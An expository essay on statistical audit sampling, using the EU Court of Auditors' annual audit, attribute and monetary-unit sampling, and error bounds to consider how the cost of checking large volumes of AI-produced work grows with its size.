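# Statistical audit sampling as a model for how the cost of checking AI work grows

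## What does an auditor learn from checking a sample?

Audit sampling means checking part of a large body of records to reach a conclusion about all of it. Auditors use it for invoices, payrolls, stock lists and public grants, where checking everything would cost too much. Once the body of records is large, the number of items they must check to meet a given standard hardly depends on its size. The method is therefore relevant to reviewers of AI work, who increasingly have more to check than they have people to check it. How well it applies to AI work depends on what a sample can and cannot establish. The yearly audit of European Union spending is a useful example, partly because the audited institution disputes the result.

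### The yearly audit of EU spending

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has about 970 staff. The EU treaties require it to tell the European Parliament and the Council each year whether the Union's accounts are reliable and whether the EU collected and spent money according to the rules. In 2024 the EU spent €191.1 billion from its budget. According to the court's *Annual report on the EU budget* (2025), a short guide to its findings, the auditors examined 812 transactions and estimated from them that the EU should not have paid out 3.6% of the money. For each transaction, they check whether the spending followed the rules, the costs are correct and the project met the conditions for funding, and they count any failure as an error. They do most of this work from their offices in Luxembourg, but teams of two or three also visit authorities and beneficiaries for a few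 days to a couple of weeks.

Different samples give slightly different estimates, so the Court also publishes a range. In *Our activities in 2025* (2026), it put the error in 2024 spending between 2.6% and 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The whole range is above 2%, the level at which the Court regards error as material. The Court gave an adverse opinion, which auditors give when problems are widespread. Apelblat (2026) reports in *The devil in the details* that the Court estimated an error of 3.8% for the 2025 budget and gave its seventh adverse opinion in a row.

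The population is all the items about which auditors want a conclusion, here €130.8 billion of spending for 2025. The sampling unit is what they draw and check as one item, in this case a transaction. Units can be larger or smaller than that, and the choice affects the error rate. The Court also audits the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which pays member states for reaching agreed milestones and targets. For 2024 it examined 395 milestones and targets and found irregularities with a financial effect in 12, about 3%. Errors affected six of 28 payments, about 21%. The rates differ because a payment that rests on many milestones has many chances to contain a faulty one. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the auditor counted as an item.

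The sampling frame is the full list from which the auditor draws her sample. She cannot select anything that is missing from it. For example, the Court finds EU revenue free of material error, but repeats every year that this opinion does not cover revenue that nobody reported (The Brussels Times, *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit*). Member states lose billions to tax evasion and the illicit economy, but drawing more customs entries would not reveal an import that a smuggler never declared, because it is not on the list.

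### What the 2% and the 95% mean

Materiality is the size of error that would change a decision by someone who relies on the audit. The Court and the European Commission, which manages the budget, both set it at 2%. Tolerable error is the most error the checker will accept in the population. Auditors call it the tolerable rate of deviation when they count broken rules and the tolerable misstatement when they add up money. The EU audit uses 2% for both materiality and tolerable error. That threshold is a judgment about how much error Parliament and the public can accept, which sampling can't determine.

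Confidence is one minus the accepted risk of passing a population whose error exceeds the tolerable level. An auditor who tolerates 2% error and works at 95% confidence accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a budget whose true error is above 2%. An estimate below 2% is therefore not enough for her to pass a budget. If the estimate is 1.5% but its range reaches 2.5%, she can't be confident enough that the true error is within the limit. The 95% that the Court attaches to its range is closely related to this figure. If the auditors drew many samples and built a range from each in the same way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true level.

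The sample of 812 transactions is close to decisive on whether error exceeded the 2% threshold in 2024. Its 95% range extends one percentage point either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's estimate and the truth) of about half a point. The estimate of 3.6% is therefore roughly three standard errors above the threshold. If the true level were exactly 2%, a sample would produce a figure that high about once in a thousand tries, assuming, as is usual, that such estimates follow a normal distribution.

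A sample is much weaker evidence on other questions, such as whether EU spending got worse between the two years. The estimate rose from 3.6% to 3.8%, but if the 2025 range is about as wide as the one for 2024, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.2 points.

An overall rate can also hide where the errors are, so a reader learns little from it about any particular programme. In 2024 the areas with material error made up 68.9% of the population, and the Court put their error level at 5.2%. Those areas therefore contributed about 3.6 percentage points, which is the whole of the overall estimate, and the remaining third contributed almost nothing. The areas with material error consist mainly of refunds for costs that beneficiaries claim under complicated rules, while the rest includes salaries and most direct payments to farmers.

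### Eight hundred checks against hundreds of thousands

The Commission does not trust the Court's figure. According to The Brussels Times, it objects that the Court essentially extrapolates from around 800 transactions, while the Commission's own estimate draws on "hundreds of thousands of controls done at EU and national levels". The two estimates have been far apart for years. For 2022, the Court estimated 4.2% and the Commission 1.9%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors at odds with the Commission on reporting on budgetary performance*. For cohesion spending, which supports jobs and regional development, the Court estimated 6.4% and the Commission at most 2.6%.

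Tony Murphy, the Court's President, replied that the two institutions examine different things and that the Commission is "overcooking" the disagreement over methods. He added that the Court has always warned about shortcomings in the system of audits and controls. The Court uses a random sample and regards the Commission's estimates as minimums.

The Commission's objection is statistically weak. It concerns sampling risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion from checking only a part. More checks reduce that risk, but the gap for 2022 was 2.3 points, more than twice the distance from the middle to the edge of the Court's 2024 range. If the 2022 range was similar, chance in selecting the sample is a poor explanation for the gap, and something other than sample size must account for most of it.

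One candidate is how each side picks what to check. In random selection, every unit has a known chance of entering the sample. The chances need not be equal (in monetary-unit sampling, an item's chance is proportional to its recorded value), but the auditor has to know them to use the items she checked to estimate the errors in those she didn't. An inspector who selects by judgement goes to the claims that look large, odd or risky. He may well find more errors per day that way, and it is the right approach if the aim is to recover money. But his findings can't be scaled up to the population, because he chose the items for being unlike the rest. An error rate based on such checks can be too high if inspectors look for trouble, or too low if they go where the paperwork is in order. Hundreds of thousands of controls would give a much better estimate than 812 if they were a random sample and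 the inspectors applied the same standard. The Commission's case rests on the number of controls, which doesn't show whether either condition was met.

The other possible explanations fall under non-sampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason other than having checked only a part. The most obvious is that a reviewer examines an error and fails to recognise it. If national inspectors miss errors that the Court's auditors would catch, their figures will be too low however many files they open, which would fit the Court's description of the Commission's estimates as minimums. Another is disagreement over what counts as an error. The Commission stresses that it and the member states correct errors after payment and recover the money, so part of the gap may come from counting different things. After the 2024 audit the two sides were in talks on better calculation standards, according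 to European Interest's *Commission pledges more alignment with auditors on EU budget checks*.

The Court's own figure is exposed to the same kind of risk. In a heading in its report on the 2025 budget, whose Latvian edition is *Gada pārskati par ES budžeta izpildi 2025. finanšu gadā* (2026), the Court attributes a slight reduction in the estimate to a change in how its auditors quantify procurement errors. The same payments would have produced a slightly higher estimate under the old method. Fraud is even harder to measure because, as the Court notes, standard audit procedures can have difficulty identifying deliberate deception. The auditors reported 19 suspected cases among the 812 transactions for 2024, and the range around the 3.6% estimate makes no allowance for any fraud that didn't raise suspicion.

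### Broken rules and misstated money

The Court approved the accounts in the same report in which it condemned the spending. *Auditors flag 3.8% spending errors as EU budget delivers science, recovery reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that the Court signed off the accounts for the 19th year running in October 2026. The two verdicts answer different questions. The financial question is whether the EU recorded its payments, debts and assets at the right amounts and, if not, how much money the accounts misstate. The compliance question is whether somebody followed a rule. For example, the EU can record the exact amount of a payment to a company that should never have received it.

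In one case from the 2024 audit, the beneficiary of an EU grant for a biogas plant in France skipped a compulsory market consultation and gave the construction contract to a firm in its own industrial group. That broke procurement law, so the auditors counted an error. The plant is in use, however, and nothing in the case suggests that anyone recorded the payment wrongly. The European Court of Auditors warns against reading its error rate as a measure of waste.

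The Court's headline figure mixes the two kinds of question somewhat, because it expresses breaches of rules as a share of money. A plain compliance test would report the share of transactions with a breach, which could be quite different if errors cluster in large or small payments. Brian Gray, formerly head of the Commission's internal audit service, questioned the usefulness of the exercise, noting that private companies get no such second opinion on their underlying transactions. In his view, the Commission should be judged on how well it keeps errors down at a reasonable cost of control, and the Court's opinion does not help with that. This is a fair complaint about the purpose of the sample, but it doesn't bear on whether the 3.6% is accurate.

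### How the cost of checking grows

The sample is small, but auditing it takes a lot of staff time. Murphy (2025), in *Presentation of the ECA's 2024 annual report*, put the annual report's share of the Court's resources at 50%. If that means half the staff, it is about 485 people, or more than half a working year for every transaction in the sample. This ratio is crude and certainly too high, since those people also audit the accounts, the revenue and the recovery fund. The staff time an audit needs depends on the hours each item takes as well as the number of items, so a sample of the same size can take more time to audit if the items get harder.

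If checking time is proportional to the size of the work raised to the power *b*, then *b* is the growth exponent. Suppose that checking 1,000 items properly takes 100 hours, and the number of items grows to 10,000. If *b* is 1, growth is linear and the check takes 1,000 hours. If *b* is 0.5, the time grows by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 316 hours. If *b* is 0, the check still takes 100 hours. When *b* is between 0 and 1, growth is sublinear, meaning that checking time rises more slowly than the number of items.

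For any two observations, dividing the logarithm of the cost ratio by the logarithm of the size ratio gives *b*. For 2018, when EU spending was €156.7 billion, the Court audited 728 transactions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. By 2024 spending was 22% higher and the sample 12% larger, which gives an exponent of about 0.55. I wouldn't rely on that number, because spending in the two years is too similar to determine an exponent reliably, some of the growth in spending is inflation, and the number of transactions is only a proxy for hours.

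The exponent matters for AI because models are producing more work, and longer pieces of it, while the time of people qualified to judge it stays scarce. A contributor to a European Court of Auditors newsletter on AI called reviewing such output for correctness "daunting". If checking effort grows linearly with output, ten times the output needs ten times the reviewers, and either the supply of experts limits how much AI work anyone can rely on or people start relying on work that nobody has checked. If the exponent is near 0, a team of fixed size could vouch for almost any volume, at a stated tolerable error and a stated confidence. If it is between 0 and 1, the team has to grow, but it can read a smaller share of the work. The population would be a body of AI work, and the sampling unit would be a single step or a whole task. The choice of unit would affect the error rate in the same way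 as the choice between milestones and payments.

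## Why does the required sample hardly depend on how much there is to check?

The growth exponent is almost exactly 0 for the simplest question an auditor can ask about a large population. Suppose a company's staff must approve every invoice before paying it, and an auditor wants to know whether they skipped the approval on more than 5% of invoices. If she draws 59 invoices at random and finds an approval on every one, she can conclude with 95% confidence that staff skipped no more than 5% of approvals. She needs 59 invoices whether the company paid 10,000 that year or a million. Auditors call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the required attribute or lacks it.

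### The chance that a sample misses every error

Let *p* be the share of items in the population that are wrong. An item drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* such items are all correct with probability of about (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The auditor has to guard against a clean sample from a bad population. She therefore sets *p* at the tolerable rate and asks how many draws bring the probability of a clean sample down to the risk she accepts, β, which is 5% if she works at 95% confidence. If the true rate is above the tolerable one, a clean sample is less likely still, so a population right at the limit is the worst case she has to plan for. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to β and taking logarithms gives

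*n* = ln β / ln(1 − *p*)

With β and *p* both at 5%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which she rounds up to 59.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so at 95% confidence the sample is roughly 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 60 items for a tolerable rate of 5%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%, each slightly more than the full formula gives. Conversely, a reviewer who has checked 300 random items and found nothing wrong can put an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate.

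### Why the size of the population drops out

The formula contains no term for the size of the population, but it is an approximation. It assumes the auditor puts each invoice back before drawing the next. In practice she sets it aside, and each correct invoice she removes slightly raises the error rate among those that remain. Norris, a statistician, argues in *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) that an audit should be modelled as drawing without replacement, because the population already holds a fixed number of errors when the auditor arrives.

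The minimum sample can be calculated exactly for a small population. If five of 100 invoices are wrong and the auditor checks 45, she misses every error only when all five are among the 55 she leaves unchecked. The first error is among those 55 with probability 55/100, the next with probability 54/99, and so on through 53/98, 52/97 and 51/96. The product is 4.6%, just under the 5% risk she accepts. With 44 checks it would be 5.1%, so 45 is the minimum.

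Plant inspectors face the same problem when they look for pests in a shipment, and their international standard lists the exact sample sizes required. The figures below come from that standard, the International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016). They are for 95% confidence and a sample with no errors.

| Items in the population | Sample at a 5% tolerable rate | Share of the population checked | Sample at a 0.1% tolerable rate |
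| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 45 | 45% | not possible (less than one error) |
| 1,000 | 57 | 5.7% | 950 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 0.59% | 2,588 |
| 100,000 | 59 | 0.059% | 2,950 |
| 200,000 or more | 59 | 0.03% or less | 2,972 |

At a 5% tolerable rate, going from 1,000 items to a million adds two checks, which is a growth exponent of 0.005.

The required sample hardly depends on the size of the population because two effects cancel. In a population ten times as large, a sample of the same size is a tenth as likely to include any particular error, but at the same error rate there are ten times as many errors to find. The auditor's chance of finding at least one therefore stays practically the same. If 5% of the items contain errors, each draw has about a 5% chance of finding one, however many items there are. The population's size matters only because each item she removes can slightly change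 the error rate among the rest, and removing 59 items from a million barely changes it.

The required sample stays nearly the same as the number of items grows only if the tolerable error is a rate. A tolerance of 5% allows five errors in 100 items and 50,000 in a million, but a checker who can accept only a fixed number of errors needs a larger sample as the items increase. The errors don't have to be independent of each other, because the auditor picks the items at random. One comment to the IPPC on its draft standard made this point about pests that gather in one part of a shipment.

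The last column of the table shows that whether a population counts as "large" depends on the size of the sample. At a tolerable rate of 0.1%, the sample nearly triples between 1,000 and 10,000 items, an exponent of about 0.44, and levels off only when the population reaches the tens of thousands. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide for practitioners from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, suggests that auditors can generally treat any population above 5,000 as infinite. That works for the rates the institute's members usually test, but at 0.1% a population of 5,000 needs 2,253 checks, about a quarter fewer than an infinite one. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's current manual for government audits, gives a more general rule in a footnote, that a smaller population generally has little effect unless the sample exceeds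 10% of it.

Checking a fixed percentage, as many people instinctively do, gives very little assurance on small batches and wastes work on large ones. The IPPC gives the example of an inspector who checks 2% of each shipment and wants to detect an infestation of 10%. In a shipment of 100 units, she checks two and has only a 19% chance of finding anything. In a shipment of 3,000, she checks 60 and has a 99.8% chance. For a 95% chance, she would need to check 25 units in the smaller shipment and 29 in the larger one.

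### What does make the sample larger

The sample size depends mostly on the tolerable error rate. The sample is close to 3/*p*, where *p* is that rate, so halving the rate roughly doubles the sample. With no errors expected and 95% confidence, AICPA lists 14 items for a tolerable rate of 20%, 29 for 10%, 74 for 4% and 149 for 2%. At 0.1%, the exact formula gives 2,995. Someone who reviews AI-written work and can tolerate only one faulty item in a million would need about three million clean checks. That number would stay about the same however much work there was to check, but no team could read that many items.

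Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra items. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the accepted risk, so each tenfold cut in risk adds the same number of items. At a 5% tolerable rate, the auditor needs 45 items for 90% confidence, 90 for 99% and 135 for 99.9%.

The remaining factor is how many errors she allows in the sample. The 59-item plan fails the population if a single item is wrong. Even if the true rate is 1%, a fifth of the limit, a sample of 59 contains at least one error about 45% of the time. A plan that allows one error fails such populations less often, but it needs more items to keep the risk of passing a bad population at 5%. With 93 items from a population at the 5% limit, the chance of no errors is 0.8% and the chance of exactly one is 4.1%, for a total just under 5%. Allowing two errors takes 124 items. A population with a true rate of 1% fails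 about 24% of the time with the 93-item plan and 13% with the 124-item plan.

The required sample grows steeply as the expected error rate approaches the tolerable rate. For a tolerable rate of 5%, AICPA lists 181 items if the auditor expects 2% of the population to be wrong and 361 if she expects 3%, but adds that samples this large are included for illustration and may not be worth their cost. Audit samples are small when the expected error rate is far below the tolerable rate, so a checker whose population is only slightly better than the limit will need several hundred items to show that it meets the limit.

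An auditor can't extend a smaller sample to meet the larger plan unless she planned the stages beforehand. Suppose she checks 59 items, finds one error, and draws 34 more in the hope of passing under the 93-item plan. The population now has two chances to pass. If the true error rate is 5%, it would pass about 7.5% of the time, so her confidence is no longer 95%. GAO treats extending a sample as generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it in advance, and the IPPC rules out repeating a sample to get a different result.

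### Tests of controls

Many audits before the twentieth century covered every transaction of the period, according to the AICPA, but auditors started sampling as American companies rapidly grew too large to check completely. Statistical methods came much later. In 1955, the accountants' institute asked several practitioners how much they would check in the same case and found no clear pattern in their answers. It did not confirm that its standards permitted statistical sampling until 1962.

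The most common use today is the test of controls, in which the auditor checks whether staff follow a procedure meant to prevent errors, such as approving invoices. GAO has federal auditors work at 90% confidence with a tolerable deviation rate of 5%. They check 45 items if they will accept no deviations, 78 if they will accept one, and 105, 132 or 158 if they will accept two, three or four. They pick the items at random or at regular intervals, regardless of the amount of money involved. If an auditor finds one deviation among 45 items, the control fails the 5% test, but the sample still supports a limit of 10%, so she may rely on the control to a lesser degree. If she finds two, she has to conclude that the control doesn't work.

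Forty-five items is very little evidence about a government department, and GAO's reasons for accepting it don't always apply elsewhere. GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors also learn about controls from interviews, observation and tests of the amounts themselves. A checker who had only the sample would want higher confidence. A 5% tolerable rate is also loose. AICPA's guide suggests 2% to 7% for controls on which the auditor relies heavily and up to 20% for those on which she relies little. Such rates are acceptable because a broken rule is often harmless. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be proper and correctly entered. If every deviation were itself a serious mistake, as a wrong dose or a faulty line of code can be, nobody would accept one in twenty, and the sample would have to be larger.

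After the test, the auditor turns the number of deviations into an upper limit on the rate in the population. In AICPA's tables, reprinted by the textbook publisher McGraw Hill, 60 items with no deviations give an upper limit of 4.9% at 95% confidence. One deviation raises it to 7.7% and two raise it to 10.2%. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, which is below a 5% limit, but a population with 10% wrong would produce a sample that good about one time in twenty, so the auditor can't rule it out. With 500 items, ten deviations, a rate of 2%, would give an upper limit of 3.4%.

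The international standard on audit sampling, ISA 530, lists the factors that influence sample size, with one list for tests of controls and another for tests of recorded amounts. In the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the entry for an increase in the number of sampling units is "Negligible effect" in both lists. Samples based on money are an exception, because their size depends on the total value unless materiality rises with it. The entry seems unlikely to change for now, because the latest proposals from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, concern three other standards. Those proposals, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), were prompted partly by new technology and are open for comment until December 15, 2026.

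Next to the same entry, IAASA warns that for small populations sampling may be less efficient than other ways of getting the evidence. The exact calculation shows why. In a population of 25 items, a 5% tolerable rate amounts to a single error, and the auditor must check 24 items to have a 95% chance of finding it. In a population of 50, she must check 39. With samples this large, she may as well check everything, which also eliminates sampling risk. Sampling saves much work only when the population is larger.

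### Estimating a rate costs more than testing a limit

From a clean sample of 59, the auditor can conclude that the rate is probably below 5%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 3%. Some compliance audits need the actual figure. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays clinics and pharmacies for the claims they submit, and auditors in California check whether the claims were justified. *Sample Design for Medicaid and Healthcare Audits* (Norris, 2018) explains that these auditors extrapolate the amount wrongly claimed from a sample to the whole population, and that the provider has to pay back that sum or one based on it. The populations can be large. Norris's companion paper lists one of 1.7 million claims.

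Her sample-size formula includes the number of claims, but for a large population it reduces to

*n* = *z*²σ² / *e*²

where *e* is the margin of error per claim, σ is the standard deviation of the error from claim to claim, and *z* is 1.96 at 95% confidence. The population size has dropped out again. The margin appears squared, however, so halving it quadruples the sample. If about 5% of items are wrong and the auditor wants to know the rate to within two percentage points, she needs about 460 items. To know it to within one point she needs about 1,800, and to within half a point about 7,300. In a test against a limit, by contrast, halving the tolerable rate only doubles the sample, as long as the auditor expects no errors.

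If a sample contains no errors, the estimation formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the auditor knew the error rate exactly, because it calculates the margin from how much the errors in the sample vary. Norris recommends using an exact bound on the error rate in that case, which the zero-error formula provides.

Published audits often report an estimate even when readers mainly want to know whether error is above a limit. The EU's auditors needed 812 transactions to estimate error for 2024 with a range of one percentage point either side. To halve that range, they would need about 3,250 transactions, whether the EU's budget was €191 billion or ten times as much.

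## How does materiality set the sample in a financial audit?

A clean sample of invoices can show that at most 5% of them are wrong, but a financial auditor needs to know how much money is wrong. Suppose a company's ledger lists 20,000 unpaid customer invoices worth €100 million in all. If 5% are wrong, those could be 1,000 invoices for €50 each or the 1,000 largest, which may hold half the money. Auditors therefore sample euros instead of invoices. In monetary-unit sampling, every recorded euro is equally likely to be selected, and the auditor checks the invoice that contains it. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) asked the sampling experts of six international firms about their rules. Four of the firms stressed statistical methods for testing amounts, and monetary-unit sampling was the dominant one.

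### From materiality to a number of draws

The auditor starts from materiality for the accounts as a whole, say €4 million. She then sets a lower limit for any single ledger, called the tolerable misstatement, which here is €3 million. As IAASA explains, this limit has to leave a margin for errors in several ledgers that are each below €4 million but could together exceed it, and for errors she may fail to detect.

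That is 3% of the ledger. The rule of three applies as before, with money in place of items:

*n* = recorded value × confidence factor ÷ tolerable misstatement

The confidence factor is the negative natural logarithm of the accepted risk, which is about 3.0 for a risk of 5%. The formula gives €100 million × 3.0 ÷ €3 million, or 100 draws. If the auditor tolerated the full €4 million, she would need 75, so the €1 million margin adds 25 draws.

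The number of invoices again doesn't affect the sample size, and their total value cancels out as long as the tolerable misstatement stays at 3% of it.

### Drawing by interval

The auditor divides €100 million by 100 draws to get an interval of €1 million. She picks a random starting point within the first interval, for example the 370,000th euro. Then she adds up the invoices in order and selects the one that takes the running total past €370,000, the one that takes it past €1,370,000, and so on to the end of the ledger. The AICPA compares each selected dollar to a hook that pulls up the whole balance it belongs to.

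An invoice for €10,000 has a 1% chance of selection, and one for €500,000 has a 50% chance. The auditor is certain to draw any invoice of €1 million or more. She may draw a very large invoice twice but checks it only once, so 100 draws can leave her with fewer than 100 invoices to check.

The method is much weaker against understatement. An invoice recorded at too low a value has too few euros in the ledger, and an omitted invoice has none. This weakness also helps anyone who wants to hide something. To find omissions, the auditor needs a different sampling frame. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's sampling standard for audits of listed companies in the US, gives the example of unrecorded debts to suppliers. The auditor can look for these by sampling payments the company made after year-end.

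### What one wrong invoice does to the result

Suppose that 99 of the 100 draws are correct and one leads to an invoice recorded at €10,000 on which the customer owes only €6,000. The overstatement is 40% of the recorded value, a share that auditors call the taint. The auditor now calculates an upper bound for the misstatement in the whole ledger:

upper bound = €3.0 million + €0.4 million + €0.3 million = €3.7 million

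The first term, basic precision, is the confidence factor times the interval. It is the bound she would have reported if all 100 draws had been correct, because even then she couldn't have ruled out that 3% of the euros were wrong.

The second term is the projected error. Each selected euro represents an interval of €1 million, and 40% of this one is wrong, so she projects €400,000 of error onto the ledger. A €100 invoice with the same taint would add just as much, because the invoice's size doesn't affect the projection unless it is larger than the interval. She is certain to check invoices that large, so their errors count at the actual amount and need no allowance for sampling risk.

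The third term is an extra allowance, because the ledger could be worse if the sample contains one error than if it contains none. At a 5% risk, the confidence factor rises from 3.00 with no errors to 4.75 with one, an increase of 1.75. The projection already accounts for 1.00 of that, and the remaining 0.75 times €400,000 gives €300,000. With more errors, she ranks the taints from largest to smallest and multiplies them by the successive increases in the factor (1.75, 1.55, 1.46 and so on). Pairing the largest taint with the largest multiplier keeps the bound cautious.

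The ledger fails because €3.7 million is more than the €3 million she can tolerate. Her best estimate of the misstatement is only €400,000, and the error she found is €4,000. Failing means that she can't rule out a misstatement above €3 million at 95% confidence. Finding any overstatement in the sample would have made this ledger fail, because basic precision alone already equaled her €3 million tolerance.

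An auditor who expects some errors therefore plans a larger sample. One of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed assumes an expected misstatement of 20% of the tolerable amount, which is €600,000 here. The AICPA's method multiplies that by 1.6, subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement, and divides the remaining €2.04 million by 3.0. This gives an interval of €680,000 and a sample of about 147. With that plan, the same 40% taint gives an upper bound of €2.5 million, and the ledger passes. Two of the other firms often plan for no misstatement, which gives smaller samples, but a single error can then push the upper bound above the tolerable misstatement.

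If the ledger fails, the auditor can do other tests or draw a second sample. The AICPA describes halving the interval and keeping the same starting point, which adds another 100 draws. If the new draws are all correct, the bound falls to €1.85 million. This gives the ledger a second chance to pass, but in this example, if 3% of the euros were wholly wrong, it would raise the risk of passing the ledger by less than one percentage point.

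She could also declare the error an anomaly and not project it, which would remove €700,000 from the bound and leave only the €4,000. IAASA permits this in "extremely rare" circumstances, after further work to show that the error doesn't represent the rest of the ledger. Firms differ in what they allow. One prohibits it, while the expert from another said teams do it in fewer than half of their samples and don't have to consult anyone outside the team. Another expert said teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. Either practice undermines the mathematics, because the few errors in a sample provide most of its evidence about the ledger.

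### Smaller samples through other evidence

Auditors seldom rely on the sample alone. PCAOB describes a model that splits the risk of missing a material misstatement into four parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × risk of other tests × risk of the sample

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it. The third factor is the chance that the auditor's other tests miss it, such as a comparison of this year's sales with last year's. The fourth factor is the risk she can accept for the sample, which she calculates by dividing the audit risk by the product of the other three.

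The table assumes an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. The accepted risks come from the PCAOB, and the numbers of draws come from applying the formula to the €100 million ledger.

| Chance that controls miss a material error | Chance that other tests miss it | Accepted risk for the sample | Draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 100 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 77 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 54 |
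| 50% | 30% | 33% | 37 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 24 |

If the auditor believes that the client's controls would catch a material misstatement half the time, she can accept a 10% risk that the sample misses one. The confidence factor then falls from 3.0 to 2.3, and the sample from 100 to 77. This reduction relies on her trust in the controls. If they catch nothing, she has a 10% risk of passing a ledger with 3% of its value wrong, twice the 5% she intended.

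She also has to test whether the controls work. That takes at least 45 checks under GAO's rule, more than the 23 invoice checks she saves. Testing the controls still makes sense if one test supports several ledgers, or if looking for an approval takes much less time than confirming a debt.

Christensen and colleagues report that firms use confidence levels from about 95% down to 30% for tests of amounts. The lowest applies when the auditor rates the other risks as low and her comparisons are effective. At 30% confidence, the example ledger needs 12 draws. If 3% of the ledger's euros were wholly wrong, a sample of 12 would miss all the errors about 70% of the time, so nearly all the assurance has to come from other evidence. Most of the firms' samples contain between 10 and 100 items, but one can infer little from these sizes about how much checking a conclusion needs without knowing what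 other evidence the auditor had.

Multiplying the risks also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A manager who can override the controls may also be able to make this year's sales look plausible beside last year's, and the product then understates the risk. The PCAOB's appendix further assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible.

The inputs remain matters of judgement. In an AICPA example, an invented bank has $5 million of loans, and the tolerable misstatement is $55,000. The auditor relies little on the bank's controls and uses the sample as his main test. He still accepts a 10% risk, although the audit risk model would allow barely more than 5% if audit risk were set at 5%. His plan requires 289 draws, covering 281 customers. Only 200 of them answer his letters, so he needs other evidence for 81 loans. Two loans are overstated by a total of $920, and the upper bound on misstatement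 is $43,735, which is below the tolerable amount.

### Large items and similar groups

The PCAOB says auditors should individually examine items for which no sampling risk is acceptable, such as those whose misstatement could by itself reach the tolerable amount. All six firms in the survey require or encourage this. In the €100 million ledger, it applies to invoices of €3 million or more. There can be at most 33 of these, however many invoices the ledger contains, so this part of the work is also limited. Drawing by interval covers more items, because it selects every invoice of €1 million or more.

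An auditor can cover most of the money by examining a few large items in full. In an AICPA example, a company bought $2 million of equipment and buildings in a year. Five purchases accounted for $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones made up the other $400,000. The auditor can check the five, then use her other evidence to decide whether to sample the rest.

An auditor can also stratify the remaining items, which means dividing them into groups, usually by value, and drawing a separate sample from each. Items within a group vary less than items in the ledger as a whole, so she needs fewer of them for the same precision. She can also group items by risk. If she is testing how much the company should set aside for customers who won't pay, for example, she can group debts by age. She projects the errors in each group separately and adds up the results.

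Stratifying items by value can greatly reduce the sample size an audit needs. Neter and Loebbecke (1975), in *Behavior of major statistical estimators in sampling accounting populations*, built test ledgers from real audit data and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each. Swinamer (1996) reprints their results in *Statistical Methods in Auditing*. For one manufacturer's receivables (money that customers owed it), they estimated the correct total from the average correct amount per item. The standard error was 35.7% of the total without stratification, too large to be useful in an audit, and 0.9% with the items divided into 20 groups by value. An unstratified sample would need to be more than 1,000 times as large to match that precision, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size.

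Monetary-unit sampling gets much of this benefit without any groups, because it already favours the larger items.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

The usual 95% range, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, relies on estimates following a normal curve. That is a poor approximation for most ledgers, because the great majority of items contain no error.

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* (1989), a survey by the Panel on Nonstandard Mixtures of Distributions of the US National Research Council, collects the evidence on real errors. In 55 audits of receivables, the median error rate was 2.4%, and a quarter of the audits had a rate of 0.4% or less. In 26 audits of inventory, the median was 15.4%. These figures are probably too high for a typical company, because the researchers chose data sets with enough errors to study. Errors in receivables were mostly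 overstatements, whereas those in inventory included both overstatements and understatements. Many receivables ledgers also had a cluster of items with a taint of 100%, which can happen when a customer has paid and nobody has recorded the payment.

Suppose 1% of the euros in a ledger are wholly wrong. A sample of 100 then contains no error about 37% of the time, and the margin of error is zero, as it is in Norris's formula. If a sample catches only two or three small errors, the estimate and the standard error are also too low. Anderson and Teitlebaum, whom Swinamer quotes, pointed out that an auditor who uses such a standard error assumes the ledger contains no large errors, when she is supposed to find out whether it does.

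Neter and Loebbecke measured how often confidence intervals that should contain the true value 95.4% of the time actually did. When 0.5% of items were wrong, intervals based on the average error per item contained it 21% to 31% of the time, depending on the ledger. Intervals from monetary-unit samples did so only 5% of the time in the worst case. When 30% of items were wrong, the figures were much better, at 75% to 96% for the average-error method. In ledgers with only overstatements, almost all the misses put the true misstatement above the upper limit, which is the dangerous direction.

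The stratified estimate of the total did much better, and its interval contained the true value 89% to 97% of the time. But it estimates the correct total without using the recorded one, so it can indicate a misstatement even if every item in the sample is correct.

Increasing the sample size helps only gradually. The panel reprints Frost and Tamura's calculations for overstatements, where the true misstatement should exceed the upper limit 2.5% of the time. The calculations cover samples of 50 to 800 items and error rates of 1% to 16%. The result depends almost entirely on the average number of errors in a sample, which is the sample size multiplied by the error rate.

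| Average number of errors in the sample | How often the true misstatement exceeds the upper limit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 16 | 10% |
| 32 | 7% |

At an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 contains one error on average. If this pattern holds, the auditor would need about 3,200 items to bring the failure rate down to 7%, still nearly three times the interval's nominal rate. Using the wrong formula can therefore require far more checks than a tighter tolerance would.

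### How far the Stringer bound can be trusted

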